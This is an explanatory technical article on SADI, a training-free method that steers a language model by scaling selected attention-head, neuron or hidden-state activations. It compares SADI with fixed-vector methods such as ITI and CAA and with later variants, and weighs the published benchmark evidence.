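# SADI (Semantics-Adaptive Dynamic Intervention): steering a language model by scaling its own activations

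## Steering with a fixed vector, and the problem SADI addresses

Semantics-Adaptive Dynamic Intervention (SADI) changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. It requires no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Wang, Yang and Peng (2025) presented it in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They posted the first version of the paper in October 2024 and a revision in February 2025.

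SADI is a form of activation steering, which means changing some of a model's activations as it processes text in order to change its output. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the model computes inside one of its layers. The best-known earlier methods add the same fixed vector to the activations for every input, which SADI's authors think is the weak point of those methods.

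### The parts of a model that steering can change

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the hidden state (many papers say "residual stream"). After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Most of the SADI experiments use the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for each token.

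A layer consists mainly of attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads move information between token positions. Each head takes a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions and produces a short vector, which a matrix then maps into the hidden state. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each layer, and each head's vector has 128 numbers. The feed-forward network is made up of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron measures how closely the hidden state matches a stored pattern, passes the result through a non-linear function, and adds its own output vector to the hidden state, scaled by the resulting number. *Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024) defines that number as the neuron's activation.

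Steering methods mostly measure activations at the last token of a text. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text. The model also uses the activations at that position to predict the next token.

### Contrastive pairs and the mean difference

To steer a model towards a behaviour, one must first find which activations go with it. This is usually done with contrastive pairs, which join the same question once to a right or wanted answer and once to a wrong or unwanted one. Items from COPA, a test of everyday causal reasoning used in the SADI paper, are easy to turn into such pairs. Each item gives a premise and two candidate causes or effects, and the task is to pick the more plausible one. For example, the premise might be that a man broke his toe, and the candidate causes that he dropped a hammer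 on his foot or that he got a hole in his sock. The positive text is then the premise followed by the hammer answer, and the negative text is the premise followed by the sock answer.

The method runs the model on both texts, records the activations at the last token of each, and subtracts one set from the other. The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share, which here is the premise and the question (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*), but it leaves the difference between hammers and socks. Averaging over many pairs removes most of that difference, since hammers are no more likely to appear in right answers than in wrong ones. What remains should be the general difference between right and wrong answers.

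With N pairs, and writing a⁺ and a⁻ for the positive and negative activations, the mean difference is

v = (1/N) · Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

and the fixed-vector recipe is

a′ = a + αv

where a is the activation that the model computes for a new input, a′ is what the rest of the model receives in its place, and α sets the strength. The vector v is the steering vector.

### How ITI and CAA apply the recipe

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) applies the recipe at attention heads. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) wanted to make Meta's LLaMA-7B more truthful, and used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They joined each question to its true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled texts, and recorded the output of every head at the last token. For each head, they then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish true answers from false ones using only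 that head's output. Many probes did no better than chance. The best, for a head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out data.

ITI ranks the heads by probe accuracy and intervenes only on the top K. At each of these heads, it adds the vector from the average false activation to the average true one, scaled by α and by how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and α = 15. Steering along the direction the probe had learned worked less well. The share of answers both truthful and informative, measured as the product of the two rates, rose from 30.5% to 34.8% with the probe's direction and to 42.3% with the mean difference.

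Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) changes the hidden state directly at a single layer, without searching for heads. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (often cited as Rimsky et al.), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used it on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The two texts in each of their pairs differ less than those in the COPA example. Both contain the same multiple-choice question and options, and only the final letter, A or B, differs. They take the mean difference between the hidden states at that letter, multiply it by a chosen number, and add the result at every position after the user's prompt. They tried every layer, and in the 7B model layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect. A negative multiplier reduces the behaviour. Large multipliers, whether positive or negative, made the text worse.

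Both methods compute v once and then keep it fixed. Li and colleagues point out that ITI's whole intervention amounts to one constant vector per layer, so one can write it into the model's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds regardless of input, and distribute the edited model as an ordinary set of weights.

### The objection to one vector for every input

Wang and colleagues object that a fixed vector cannot adapt to the meaning of each input. Activations differ between inputs, even within one task, so a direction averaged over many examples may conflict with the model's representation of a particular input.

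Suppose an activation has two elements and the scaled steering vector αv is (0.8, −0.2). Adding αv to (1.0, 0.5) gives (1.8, 0.3), which strengthens the first element. Adding it to (−1.0, 0.5) gives (−0.2, 0.3), which nearly removes the first element. That second change does harm if the negative value helped represent the input correctly, but it is the intended correction if the negative value was the mistake.

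The argument contains an observation and a hypothesis, which need separate support. The observation, that activations vary between inputs, is safe. The SADI paper cites two earlier papers for it, both by Weixuan Wang, Wei Peng and colleagues at Edinburgh. *Sharing Matters* gave models the same test items in ten languages and sorted neurons by whether they were active in all ten versions, in several, in one or in none. In the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B, almost no neuron stayed in the same category across all the examples of a task. This criterion is strict, since one deviating example disqualifies a neuron, but the variation is real. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2023) is less relevant, because it measures how much a model's output probabilities for a fact change with the wording or context of the prompt, rather than how its activations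 change.

The hypothesis is that this variation makes a fixed vector shift the activations for some inputs in the wrong direction. Neither paper tests a steering vector, so neither provides evidence for or against it.

### What the linear representation hypothesis implies

The SADI paper also uses the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of activations, to treat the direction of an input's activations as carrying the input's meaning. It cites the formal version in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which separates three meanings of "linear". The first is that word pairs that differ in one concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, differ along a common line. The second is that a linear probe can read the concept from the model's representations.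 The third is that adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others.

That last reading is a claim about steering, and it favours the fixed vector. In Park and colleagues' setup, the probability of the next word y after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where λ(x) is the hidden state after the last layer and γ(y) is a vector that the model stores for the word. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then

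λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

Add a vector c·u to the hidden state, and the log-odds change by

c · u · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

λ(x) has dropped out, so the push has the same size and sign for every text, however much the texts' activations differ. Park and colleagues prove that, for the right u, increasing c makes the target concept more likely without changing concepts that can vary independently of it, such as whether the word is English or French. If this held wherever people steer, variation between inputs would not be an argument against a fixed vector.

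That is doubtful. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that the proofs cover only the last layer, while in experiments steering works best in the middle of the network, where no comparable theory exists. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, has known counterexamples. For instance, some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and no single vector moves every day forward by one. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues complain that much work on steering assumes it without testing it for the model, layer and feature in question.

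The word "direction" also changes meaning here. For Park and colleagues, a direction belongs to a concept and is the same for all inputs. The direction of an input's activations, however, mixes everything the model represents about that input, relevant or not. The hypothesis does not imply that this mixture is a good direction to steer in.

### Evidence that fixed vectors misfire

Theory leaves the matter open, but experiments have measured how often fixed vectors fail. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of CAA on individual inputs, where earlier work had mostly reported averages. The vector had the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs, and in many of the datasets it did so on almost half. This was partly because the effect depended on whether the wanted answer was A or B, or yes or no, even though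 Tan and colleagues had balanced the training pairs. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that reviews these experiments, the behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama 2 7B were largely the same ones that were hard to steer in Qwen-14B.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar results when they ran CAA on 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. On about a third of the test questions (3% to 50%, depending on the dataset), the vector made the wanted answer less likely relative to the unwanted one, which does not necessarily mean that the model's choice changed. They also found that steering works well and seldom backfires when each training pair's difference, a⁺ − a⁻, lines up closely with the average over all pairs. In the least steerable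 datasets, the differences point in many directions, and some are perpendicular to the steering vector.

This is good evidence that one vector does not suit every input. It is weaker evidence for SADI's diagnosis, which concerns the input's activation itself, because Braun and colleagues measured agreement between activation differences. Two inputs can have quite different activations and still need the same steering vector.

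Li and colleagues had found a sign of the same problem in ITI. When they trained a second probe at right angles to the first, it still separated true answers from false ones better than chance, so a single direction did not capture everything the head encoded about truth. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on this kind of finding by grouping the activations at each head into clusters, computing a separate steering vector for each matched pair of clusters, and choosing a vector based on where the current input falls. On TruthfulQA, this beat the best input-independent method by 9.9% on average across the models tested. The method still adds vectors, so the result supports letting the direction depend on the input but does not test multiplication.

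In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) observe that ITI and CAA steer every input, whether or not it needs steering, which degrades the model on harmless text. They instead reduce the steering strength when a classifier finds nothing to correct.

SADI uses the contrastive pairs only to locate the elements that matter. It then multiplies the current input's activations at those elements by a constant, instead of adding a vector averaged over other inputs.

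## How SADI chooses which parts of the model to change

SADI selects which parts of the model to change once per task, before it steers anything. It takes at most 1,000 contrastive pairs for each task and computes D, the mean difference between the paired last-token activations. D covers every layer, whereas the mean difference in CAA covers only one.

SADI then makes a mask, M, by replacing the K largest entries of D with 1 and all the others with 0.

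Suppose a model had only four activations, and two pairs gave the differences (1.2, −0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.8, −0.2). Then

D = (0.9, −0.1, 0.6, 0.05)

and with K = 2 the two largest entries are the first and the third, so

M = (1, 0, 1, 0)

SADI then discards the values 0.9 and 0.6, which a fixed-vector method would add, and keeps only their positions. A second setting, δ, controls how strongly SADI scales the activations there.

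Because SADI needs only the positions, an error in D does no harm unless it moves an entry across the cutoff. This may be why the method needs little data. Wang and colleagues found that about 150 pairs were enough on COPA. Finding the positions also takes little compute, because it requires running the model forwards but not training it. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) timed this stage on Google's Gemma-2-9B with one Nvidia H100 processor. SADI took 14 minutes 41 seconds for the pairs of seven tasks, and ITI, which also trains probes, took 18 minutes 39 seconds. Feng, Li and colleagues used SADI as a baseline for their own method, AUSteer, which scales single activation dimensions. AUSteer needed 300 to 500 pairs to do about as well as it did with 1,000.

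### What serves as the wrong answer

For multiple-choice tasks, the negative text uses a random wrong option. TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with free-text answers, has no wrong options, so Wang and colleagues use a blank instead. For ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, the contrast is between harmless and toxic text.

For TriviaQA, SADI pairs a right answer with a blank instead of a wrong answer. Pairing right answers with wrong ones isolates correctness, at least on average, but a right answer and a blank also differ in whether the text contains an answer at all. D will pick up both differences, so the elements that SADI selects here may have as much to do with giving an answer as with giving the right one.

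How similar the wrong answer is to the right one seems to matter less. When Feng and colleagues replaced the random wrong option with the wrong answer closest in meaning to the right one, AUSteer's average accuracy over five reasoning and arithmetic tasks on Llama 2 7B Chat rose only from 61.34% to 61.53%. That result is for AUSteer's selection rule, but the rule uses the same activation differences as SADI's.

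### Two gaps in the published rule

Wang and colleagues leave two details of the selection unclear, and both affect which elements end up in the mask.

One question is whether "largest" takes account of the sign. It makes no difference in the example above, but if the second entry of D were −0.7 instead of −0.1, ranking by signed value would still give (1, 0, 1, 0), while ranking by absolute value would give (1, 1, 0, 0). A large negative entry belongs to an activation that is typically lower on right answers than on wrong ones. Such an activation clearly carries information about the task, but it is not obvious that it should be treated the same way as one that is higher on right answers. AUSteer selects both kinds and gives them scaling factors of opposite sign. SADI has a single δ for the whole mask, so if it ranked by absolute value, it would scale both kinds in the same direction.

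The other gap is how SADI-HEAD, the variant that works on attention heads, selects what to change. In Llama 2 7B, D has 128 entries for each head. SADI-HEAD could rank the entries of all heads individually, so that K counts single entries and the mask might include three from one head and none from its neighbour. Or it could reduce each head's 128 entries to one score and select whole heads, so that K = 64 covers 8,192 entries.

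The second option would also need a rule for scoring each head, since different rules can rank heads differently. Suppose two heads have only two dimensions each, with entries in D of (0.9, −0.9) and (0.3, 0.3). The second head scores higher by plain average (0.3 versus 0), but the first scores higher by vector length (about 1.27 versus 0.42).

Later users of the method have not settled whether SADI-HEAD changes whole heads or individual numbers within them. Feng and colleagues describe SADI as changing between 2 and 64 whole heads, including all 128 numbers in each. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik reimplemented SADI-HEAD in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) to compare steering methods. They write that it identifies critical attention heads, but also that its mask selects the top K elements, which could mean heads or individual numbers. Two groups that report results for "SADI-HEAD" may therefore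 have run different methods.

### Heads, neurons or hidden states

Wang and colleagues tested the selection on three kinds of component. SADI-HEAD works on the outputs of the attention heads, SADI-NEURON on the neurons in the feed-forward networks, and SADI-HIDDEN on the hidden state after each layer.

| Variant | Candidates in Llama 2 7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks, Llama 2 7B Chat | BoolQ accuracy, Mistral-7B (71.80 unsteered) |
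|---|---|---|---|
| SADI-HEAD | 1,024 heads, with 131,072 numbers in all | 70.08 | 67.38 |
| SADI-NEURON | 352,256 neurons | 67.24 | 74.61 |
| SADI-HIDDEN | 131,072 numbers | 66.14 | 49.43 |

On Llama 2 7B Chat, the head variant is clearly the best. Wang and colleagues write that all three variants outperform ITI and CAA, but by their own averages only SADI-HEAD does, and the other two score below both older methods. So on this model, the advantage over fixed vectors depends on choosing the right component as well as on SADI's general method.

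The best component to steer depends on the model. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, steering the heads of Mistral-7B lowers accuracy by more than four points, while steering the neurons raises it by almost three. Steering the hidden state brings accuracy down to 49.43%, below the 62% or so that the model would get by always answering "yes". The same is true of AUSteer. Its feed-forward version had a higher average than its head version on Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma-2-9B, but the head version was ahead on Qwen3-8B, by 83.21% to 81.50%.

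Anyone applying SADI to a new model therefore has to tune K, δ and the component, which takes labelled examples. Published comparisons mostly don't tune the component. Feng and colleagues and Luo and colleagues used SADI-HEAD as their only SADI baseline, even on models for which Wang and colleagues had not compared the variants. If some of those models behave like Mistral-7B, the figures understate what SADI can do.

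### Does it matter which elements SADI picks?

Wang and colleagues tested the mask by replacing it with a random one. On StoryCloze, where the model chooses the sensible ending for a short story, accuracy fell from 79.75% to 71.87%. On Winogrande, where it picks which of two candidates fits a gap in a sentence, accuracy fell only from 53.04% to 52.88%.

The StoryCloze result is good evidence that it matters which activations SADI selects, but on Winogrande the selection made almost no difference. Without steering, Llama 2 7B Chat answers 645 of the 1,267 test items correctly (50.91%), hardly better than guessing. It answers 670 correctly with a random mask and 672 with SADI's mask, so scaling randomly chosen activations gives nearly all of the improvement.

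An experiment by Feng and colleagues on the same model supports the same conclusion. They shrank the lowest-ranked dimensions instead of amplifying the highest-ranked ones. This did much worse on COPA, scoring 71.6% against 82.8%, but on Winogrande the two approaches scored almost the same, at 53.12% and 53.28%. A gain on Winogrande with this model is therefore weak evidence for any particular way of choosing elements.

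Wang and colleagues found little overlap between the elements SADI chooses for different tasks. Feng and colleagues found the same with AUSteer on Gemma-2-9B, across seven tasks ranging from arithmetic to detoxification. This suggests that SADI does not find a general set of "correctness" elements that could be selected once and reused for every task. Each new task therefore needs its own pairs.

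A mask seems to carry over between languages when the task stays the same. XCOPA is a translation of COPA into eleven languages, including Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. Wang and colleagues selected the elements using English pairs, applied the mask to the translated questions, and report that it helped there too. The selected elements are therefore unlikely to be tied to particular English words, and a user who has only English pairs can still steer the model in a language that has none.

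### Size, depth and consistency

Feng and colleagues object to ranking elements by the size of their difference. Activations tend to grow with depth, so the same value in D is a smaller relative change in a late layer than in an early one. Suppose activations are typically around 1 in layer 5 and around 10 in layer 30. A difference of 0.2 in layer 5 is then a 20% change and a difference of 0.3 in layer 30 is a 3% change, but SADI ranks the second higher.

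AUSteer avoids the problem by counting. For each dimension, it takes the share of pairs in which the activation is higher on the right answer, r⁺, and the share in which it is lower, r⁻. The dimension's score is

s = max(r⁺, r⁻)

A dimension that separates right answers from wrong ones in every pair scores 1, and one that is unrelated to the answer scores about 0.5, regardless of the layer or how large the activations are.

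SADI and AUSteer can rank dimensions differently even within a layer. Suppose that over four pairs, one dimension has the differences 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has 4, −1, −1 and −0.4. The averages are 0.1 and 0.4, so SADI ranks the second dimension higher, even though its high average comes entirely from one pair. The counting scores are 1 and 0.75, so AUSteer ranks the first higher.

In practice the difference is small. Feng and colleagues tested the feed-forward version of AUSteer on Gemma-2-9B, changing only the selection rule. Average accuracy over five tasks was 83.96% with counting, 83.12% with SADI's ranking by the size of activation differences, and 79.08% with random selection. The unsteered model scores 78.21%, so ranking by size gives about 85% of the improvement that counting does, and random selection gives about 15%. This is probably the most favourable test of SADI's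 selection rule, and it comes from a group with a competing method.

The location of the selected dimensions also suggests that the depth bias is mild. AUSteer's scores do not depend on size, but most of its high-scoring dimensions on COPA are in the middle and later layers as well. Wang and colleagues associate the middle layers with reasoning and the later ones with producing language. Even if that explanation is wrong, a preference for later layers does not by itself show that the ranking is faulty.

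### Helpful and harmful dimensions in one head

The other objection is that a head is too large a unit to select. When a head's output passes through its output matrix W, the result is

Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x₁₂₈w₁₂₈

where x₁ to x₁₂₈ are the head's numbers and w₁ to w₁₂₈ are the columns of W. Each number controls how much of one column enters the hidden state, and different columns favour different next words. Scaling the whole head scales all of these contributions together, including any that work against the right answer.

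Feng and colleagues steered the 7th head in layer 27 of Llama 2 7B Chat and measured accuracy on BoolQ. The unsteered model scored 70.52%, ITI 71.56% and SADI 73.70%. They then steered one dimension at a time, trying every fourth dimension of the head. Some dimensions improved accuracy and others reduced it, and steering the 84th alone gave 74.53%. Steering four helpful dimensions together raised accuracy further, but adding two harmful ones lowered it. They found the same mix of helpful and harmful dimensions in other heads and in feed-forward layers.

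The mixture itself is convincing, but the margin over SADI is less so. The difference of 0.83 points amounts to 27 of BoolQ's 3,270 test questions, and the 84th dimension stood out from 32 candidates only after all of them had been scored. With that many candidates, at least one would look good by luck. For one question whose answer was yes, Feng and colleagues show that scaling the 84th dimension made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. If it did so regardless of the question, it could raise accuracy on a test where most answers are yes without making the model any better at reading the passage.

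AUSteer became less accurate as it selected more dimensions. On COPA with Llama 2 7B Chat, its accuracy was 82.8% with fewer than 100 dimensions, 77.2% with 200, 73.2% with 500 and 70.8% with 1,000, the same as the unsteered model. SADI-HEAD reached 78.8% on the same task while scaling at least 256 dimensions, the number in two whole heads, which was the fewest in that comparison. How many dimensions a method can usefully scale evidently depends on where they are and how the method scales them.

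A fairer test of whole heads against single dimensions compares SADI-HEAD with the head version of AUSteer, which changed at most 100 numbers. Over the same five tasks, AUSteer scored 0.15 points higher on Llama 2 7B Chat, 0.78 higher on Gemma-2-9B and 2.41 higher on Qwen3-8B. These gaps do not show the effect of unit size alone, because AUSteer also sets a separate strength for each dimension. Removing that feature from AUSteer's feed-forward version lowered the score on Gemma-2-9B by 0.92 points.

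## How SADI changes the activations, and in what sense this depends on the input

Once SADI has its mask, it applies the same rule to every new input:

A′ = A + δ(A ⊙ M)

Here A is the list of activations the model computes for the current input, M is the mask, and A′ is the list the rest of the model receives instead of A. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists element by element, so A ⊙ M keeps the selected activations and sets all the others to 0. SADI multiplies that list by the setting δ and adds the result to A, so a selected activation a becomes (1 + δ)a and an unselected one stays the same.

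Take the mask from the four-element example, M = (1, 0, 1, 0), a new input with A = (0.5, 2, −0.4, 1), and δ = 1. Then A ⊙ M = (0.5, 0, −0.4, 0), and

A′ = (1.0, 2, −0.8, 1)

A fixed-vector method with the same mask would add the mean difference, D = (0.9, −0.1, 0.6, 0.05), at the selected positions:

A + δ(D ⊙ M) = (1.4, 2, 0.2, 1)

Both methods raise the first element, but they move the third in opposite directions.

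### Scaling can move an activation the wrong way

The third entry of D is 0.6, so this activation was on average 0.6 higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The fixed vector raises it from −0.4 to 0.2, while SADI lowers it to −0.8. Suppose the averages were −0.2 for right answers and −0.8 for wrong ones. The activation would then have started closer to the average for right answers, and SADI would have moved it exactly to the average for wrong ones.

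This can happen because SADI uses D only to choose positions. The sign of the input's activation determines the direction of the change. With a positive δ, SADI raises positive activations and lowers negative ones, so the change has the same sign as the entry in D only where the activation does. An activation of zero stays at zero, whereas a fixed vector can introduce something the model had not computed for that input.

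Scaling can still improve accuracy. As a simplification, suppose the log-odds of the right answer are the sum of a contribution from the selected heads and a contribution from the rest of the model. On one question the heads contribute +1 and the rest −1.5, so the total is −0.5 and the model answers wrongly. Doubling the heads' contribution makes the total +0.5, and the model answers correctly. On another question the heads contribute −1 and the rest +1.5, and the same doubling turns a right answer into a wrong one. Scaling makes the heads' contribution larger but cannot change its sign, so it helps if that contribution is usually positive when the two contributions have opposite signs.

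AUSteer solves part of the direction problem by giving each dimension its own signed multiplier. The rule of Feng and colleagues is

x̂ = x + γx

where γ is αr⁺ for a dimension that is usually higher on right answers and −αr⁻ for one that is usually lower. As before, r⁺ and r⁻ are the shares of pairs in which it is higher or lower, and α sets the overall strength.

If a dimension was lower on the right answer in every pair and its activation is 2, SADI with δ = 1 would raise it to 4 if the mask included it. AUSteer with α = 1 lowers it to 0, which is the direction the pairs indicate. But the third element of the example was higher on the right answer in both pairs, so AUSteer gives it γ = 1. Because its activation is negative, this lowers it from −0.4 to −0.8, as SADI does. Signed multipliers therefore move only positive activations in the direction the pairs indicate, and move negative ones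 the opposite way. Adding γ|x| instead of γx would correct this, but neither method does so.

Feng and colleagues write that AUSteer's rule preserves the activation's sign, but this is true only when γ is above −1. Their best reported values of α range from 8 to 100, and r⁻ is at least about 0.5 in any dimension with a negative multiplier. In those dimensions γ is therefore about −4 or lower, so AUSteer reverses the activation's sign and at least roughly triples its size, rather than just reducing it.

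### What "dynamic" means here

The title of the SADI paper refers to dynamic steering vectors, and the vector that SADI adds does vary with the input. It is (0.5, 0, −0.4, 0) in the example and would be (−1, 0, 3, 0) for an input with A = (−1, 2, 3, 1). However, SADI uses the same multiplier for both inputs, doubling the first and third elements and leaving the other two unchanged.

It follows from the formula that one can get the same effect by editing the model's weights once. Recall that each number xᵢ in a head's output multiplies its own column wᵢ of the output matrix. For a selected number,

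((1 + δ)xᵢ)wᵢ = xᵢ((1 + δ)wᵢ)

The left side is SADI's change to the activation, and the right side is an ordinary model with one column of weights multiplied by 1 + δ. The same holds for SADI-NEURON, since a neuron's activation also multiplies a fixed output vector. Changing a single weight matrix cannot reproduce the effect of SADI-HIDDEN, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state. SADI-HIDDEN has the same effect as inserting an extra layer that multiplies each element by a constant, and the constants are again the same for every input.

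SADI is exactly equivalent to editing the weights if it scales the activations at every token. The formula has no index for token position, so it does not specify which tokens are scaled. Scaling only at the last token would give a somewhat different result, because edited weights also change the activations at earlier tokens, which affect those at the last token. The multiplier would still depend on a token's position and not on the meaning of the text.

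SADI is thus dynamic in the same sense as any weight matrix. It applies a fixed rule, and the result varies with the input. Li and colleagues could store ITI in a model's bias terms, and a user could similarly store SADI-HEAD or SADI-NEURON in the model's weights.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, present the same operation as plain rescaling. They multiply the output of a few chosen heads by a single number s, and note that this is equivalent to multiplying the corresponding output weights by s. If SADI-HEAD selects whole heads, its rule is the same, with s = 1 + δ. Su et al. choose heads differently, by how closely each head's output aligns with a vector for the relevant concept.

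Their largest effects came from reversing heads. Setting s = −1 on five heads of Gemma-2-2B reduced the share of French questions that the model answered in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. Amplifying five "reasoning" heads improved results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by only 1.6%.

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) also multiplies chosen heads by a constant, and lists "global rescaling" among the limitations of its method. Reversing 32 heads in Mistral-7B cut the number of toxic responses by 34% on one set of prompts and by 51% on another. In an image-captioning model, multiplying 32 heads by 5 increased the number of words about a chosen attribute, such as colour, by more than 60%, with little loss of caption quality.

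These results make it plausible that a constant multiplier on a few heads can substantially change a model's output. They are better evidence that it can control what a model writes about than that it can improve accuracy, which most of the SADI experiments measure.

### Letting the input set the strength or the direction

SADI has no step that checks whether an input needs steering. It applies the same multiplier to a question that the model would have answered correctly anyway. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues add such a check in their method, DSAS. For each token, a classifier produces a number h between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the activation resembles those from unwanted text. If T(a) is the activation after ordinary steering, DSAS uses

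(1 − h)a + hT(a)

so that h = 0 leaves the activation alone and h = 1 applies the full change. Putting SADI's rule in for T turns a selected activation a into

(1 + hδ)a

Unlike SADI's multiplier, this one would depend on the input. With δ = 1, it would be 2 for an input that clearly needs steering and 1.1 for one with h = 0.1.

Such a check suits toxicity, which is visible in the text itself. It would probably be harder to build for a test like COPA, where an input needs steering if the model is about to choose the wrong answer.

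LinEAS, one of the methods that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues combine with DSAS, replaces each activation a with ωa + β. SADI is the special case in which β is 0 and ω is 1 + δ at the selected elements and 1 elsewhere. Adding a fixed vector is the case in which ω is 1 everywhere. LinEAS learns ω and β for each element by making the steered activations on unwanted text resemble the activations on wanted text, so the examples determine the direction of the change as well as where it is applied. This requires a training stage, which SADI avoids.

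Stoehr, Du and colleagues make the multiplier itself depend on the input in DynScalar, a variant of the method in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024), which was posted in the same month as the first version of the SADI paper. Each multiplier is a learned function of the activation vector it scales. They introduced DynScalar so that a learned intervention could carry over to prompts of different lengths.

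IDEEA uses the input to choose which of several cluster-based vectors to add, so the direction of the change depends on the input. In one version, called min-perp, Zheng Wang and colleagues pick the vector with the smallest component perpendicular to the current activation, to preserve as much of the activation's meaning as possible.

If SADI scales a whole head, the vector it adds is parallel to the head's activation, so SADI preserves the activation's direction better than IDEEA does with Min-perp. But SADI's vector, unlike every vector IDEEA can choose, need not point from wrong answers towards right ones.

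| Method | Change to an activation a | What the input determines |
|---|---|---|
| ITI, CAA | adds a fixed vector | nothing |
| SADI | multiplies selected elements by 1 + δ | the size and sign of each shift, in fixed proportion to a |
| DSAS | applies a share h of another method's change | how strongly to steer |
| DynScalar | multiplies a by a learned function of a | the multiplier |
| IDEEA | adds one of several fixed vectors | which vector to add |

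It is unknown how SADI compares with IDEEA in practice. Zheng Wang and colleagues tested IDEEA against ITI, CAA and two other methods, but not against SADI.

### Evidence for scaling over adding

Wang and colleagues tested SADI's scaling step by keeping the mask but adding the fixed values of D instead, as in the worked example. On Llama 2 7B Chat, accuracy was lower than with scaling on all three tasks.

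| Task | Scaling, A + δ(A ⊙ M) | Adding, A + δ(D ⊙ M) |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | 78.80 | 71.20 |
| StoryCloze | 79.75 | 69.42 |
| Winogrande | 53.04 | 52.56 |

The gaps on COPA and StoryCloze are large, but the comparison is fair only if each version used its own best δ, because the same δ can produce shifts of different sizes in the two formulas. If a selected activation is 5 and its entry in D is 0.5, then δ = 1 shifts the activation by 5 in the version that scales the activation and by 0.5 in the version that adds the entry from D.

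The fixed version seems to have been poorly tuned. On COPA, it scored 71.20%, only two more correct answers out of 500 than the unsteered model, which scored 70.80%. ITI also adds a mean difference at selected heads and scored 77.20% on the same test, so adding fixed values can evidently work much better than it did here. Most of the gap in this experiment may therefore be due to the choice of strength or heads. On Winogrande, the difference is about six questions out of 1,267.

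Feng and colleagues made a similar comparison on Gemma-2-9B, in the AUSteer experiment they also used to test selection rules. They kept the selected dimensions but replaced the scaling term with the mean difference. Average accuracy fell by 1.91 points to 82.05%, which preserved about two thirds of the improvement over the unsteered model and equaled SADI-HEAD's result on the same five tasks. The choice of dimensions apparently mattered more here than the choice between scaling and adding. Because AUSteer's multipliers differ in sign and size between dimensions, the 1.91 points do not measure how much scaling by SADI's single δ would improve on adding fixed values.

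Stoehr and colleagues compared the two operations more fairly, because they used gradient descent to learn both the multipliers and the added vectors for the same locations in a model. They used two synthetic tasks. In one, the prompt contains a false statement, such as that the capital of Germany is Paris, followed by a question about the capital. In the other, the model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives an object.

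On the smallest GPT-2 model, adding vectors and scaling activations did about equally well at changing the answer without disturbing the probabilities of other words. Adding worked better on the training prompts, but its performance dropped more on new ones, probably because it had far more learned numbers. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, intervening at one location per layer and token, adding takes 1,459,200 learned numbers, compared with 912 for scaling.

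This suggests that the advantage of scaling is efficiency, at least on simple tasks. But the learned multipliers strengthened some activations and weakened or reversed others as the task required, which SADI cannot do.

### Settings and running cost

Wang and colleagues varied both δ and the number of heads and found that the best combination differed from task to task, so a user cannot assume that the best values for one benchmark will be best for another.

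Feng and colleagues found the same with AUSteer. Across seven tasks and three models, the best number of dimensions ranged from 2 to 100. Within a task, the exact values mattered less. On COPA, accuracy varied by only about 1.5% as α ranged from 20 to 50 and the number of dimensions from 64 to 100. Tuning can also take little data and time. When they chose the settings for Llama 2 7B Chat with only 100 validation examples, AUSteer's average over five tasks was 61.03%, compared with 61.34% after a full search. For COPA, the short search took about five minutes on an H100.

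Very large multipliers make the selected parts outweigh everything else. Su and colleagues multiplied five heads associated with San Francisco by 10,000 and asked the model for five cities in California. It named Los Angeles and then repeated an entry about San Francisco and its Golden Gate Bridge. Similarly, when Feng and colleagues scaled a single dimension by up to 100,000, the model's output approached the mix of words that this dimension promotes.

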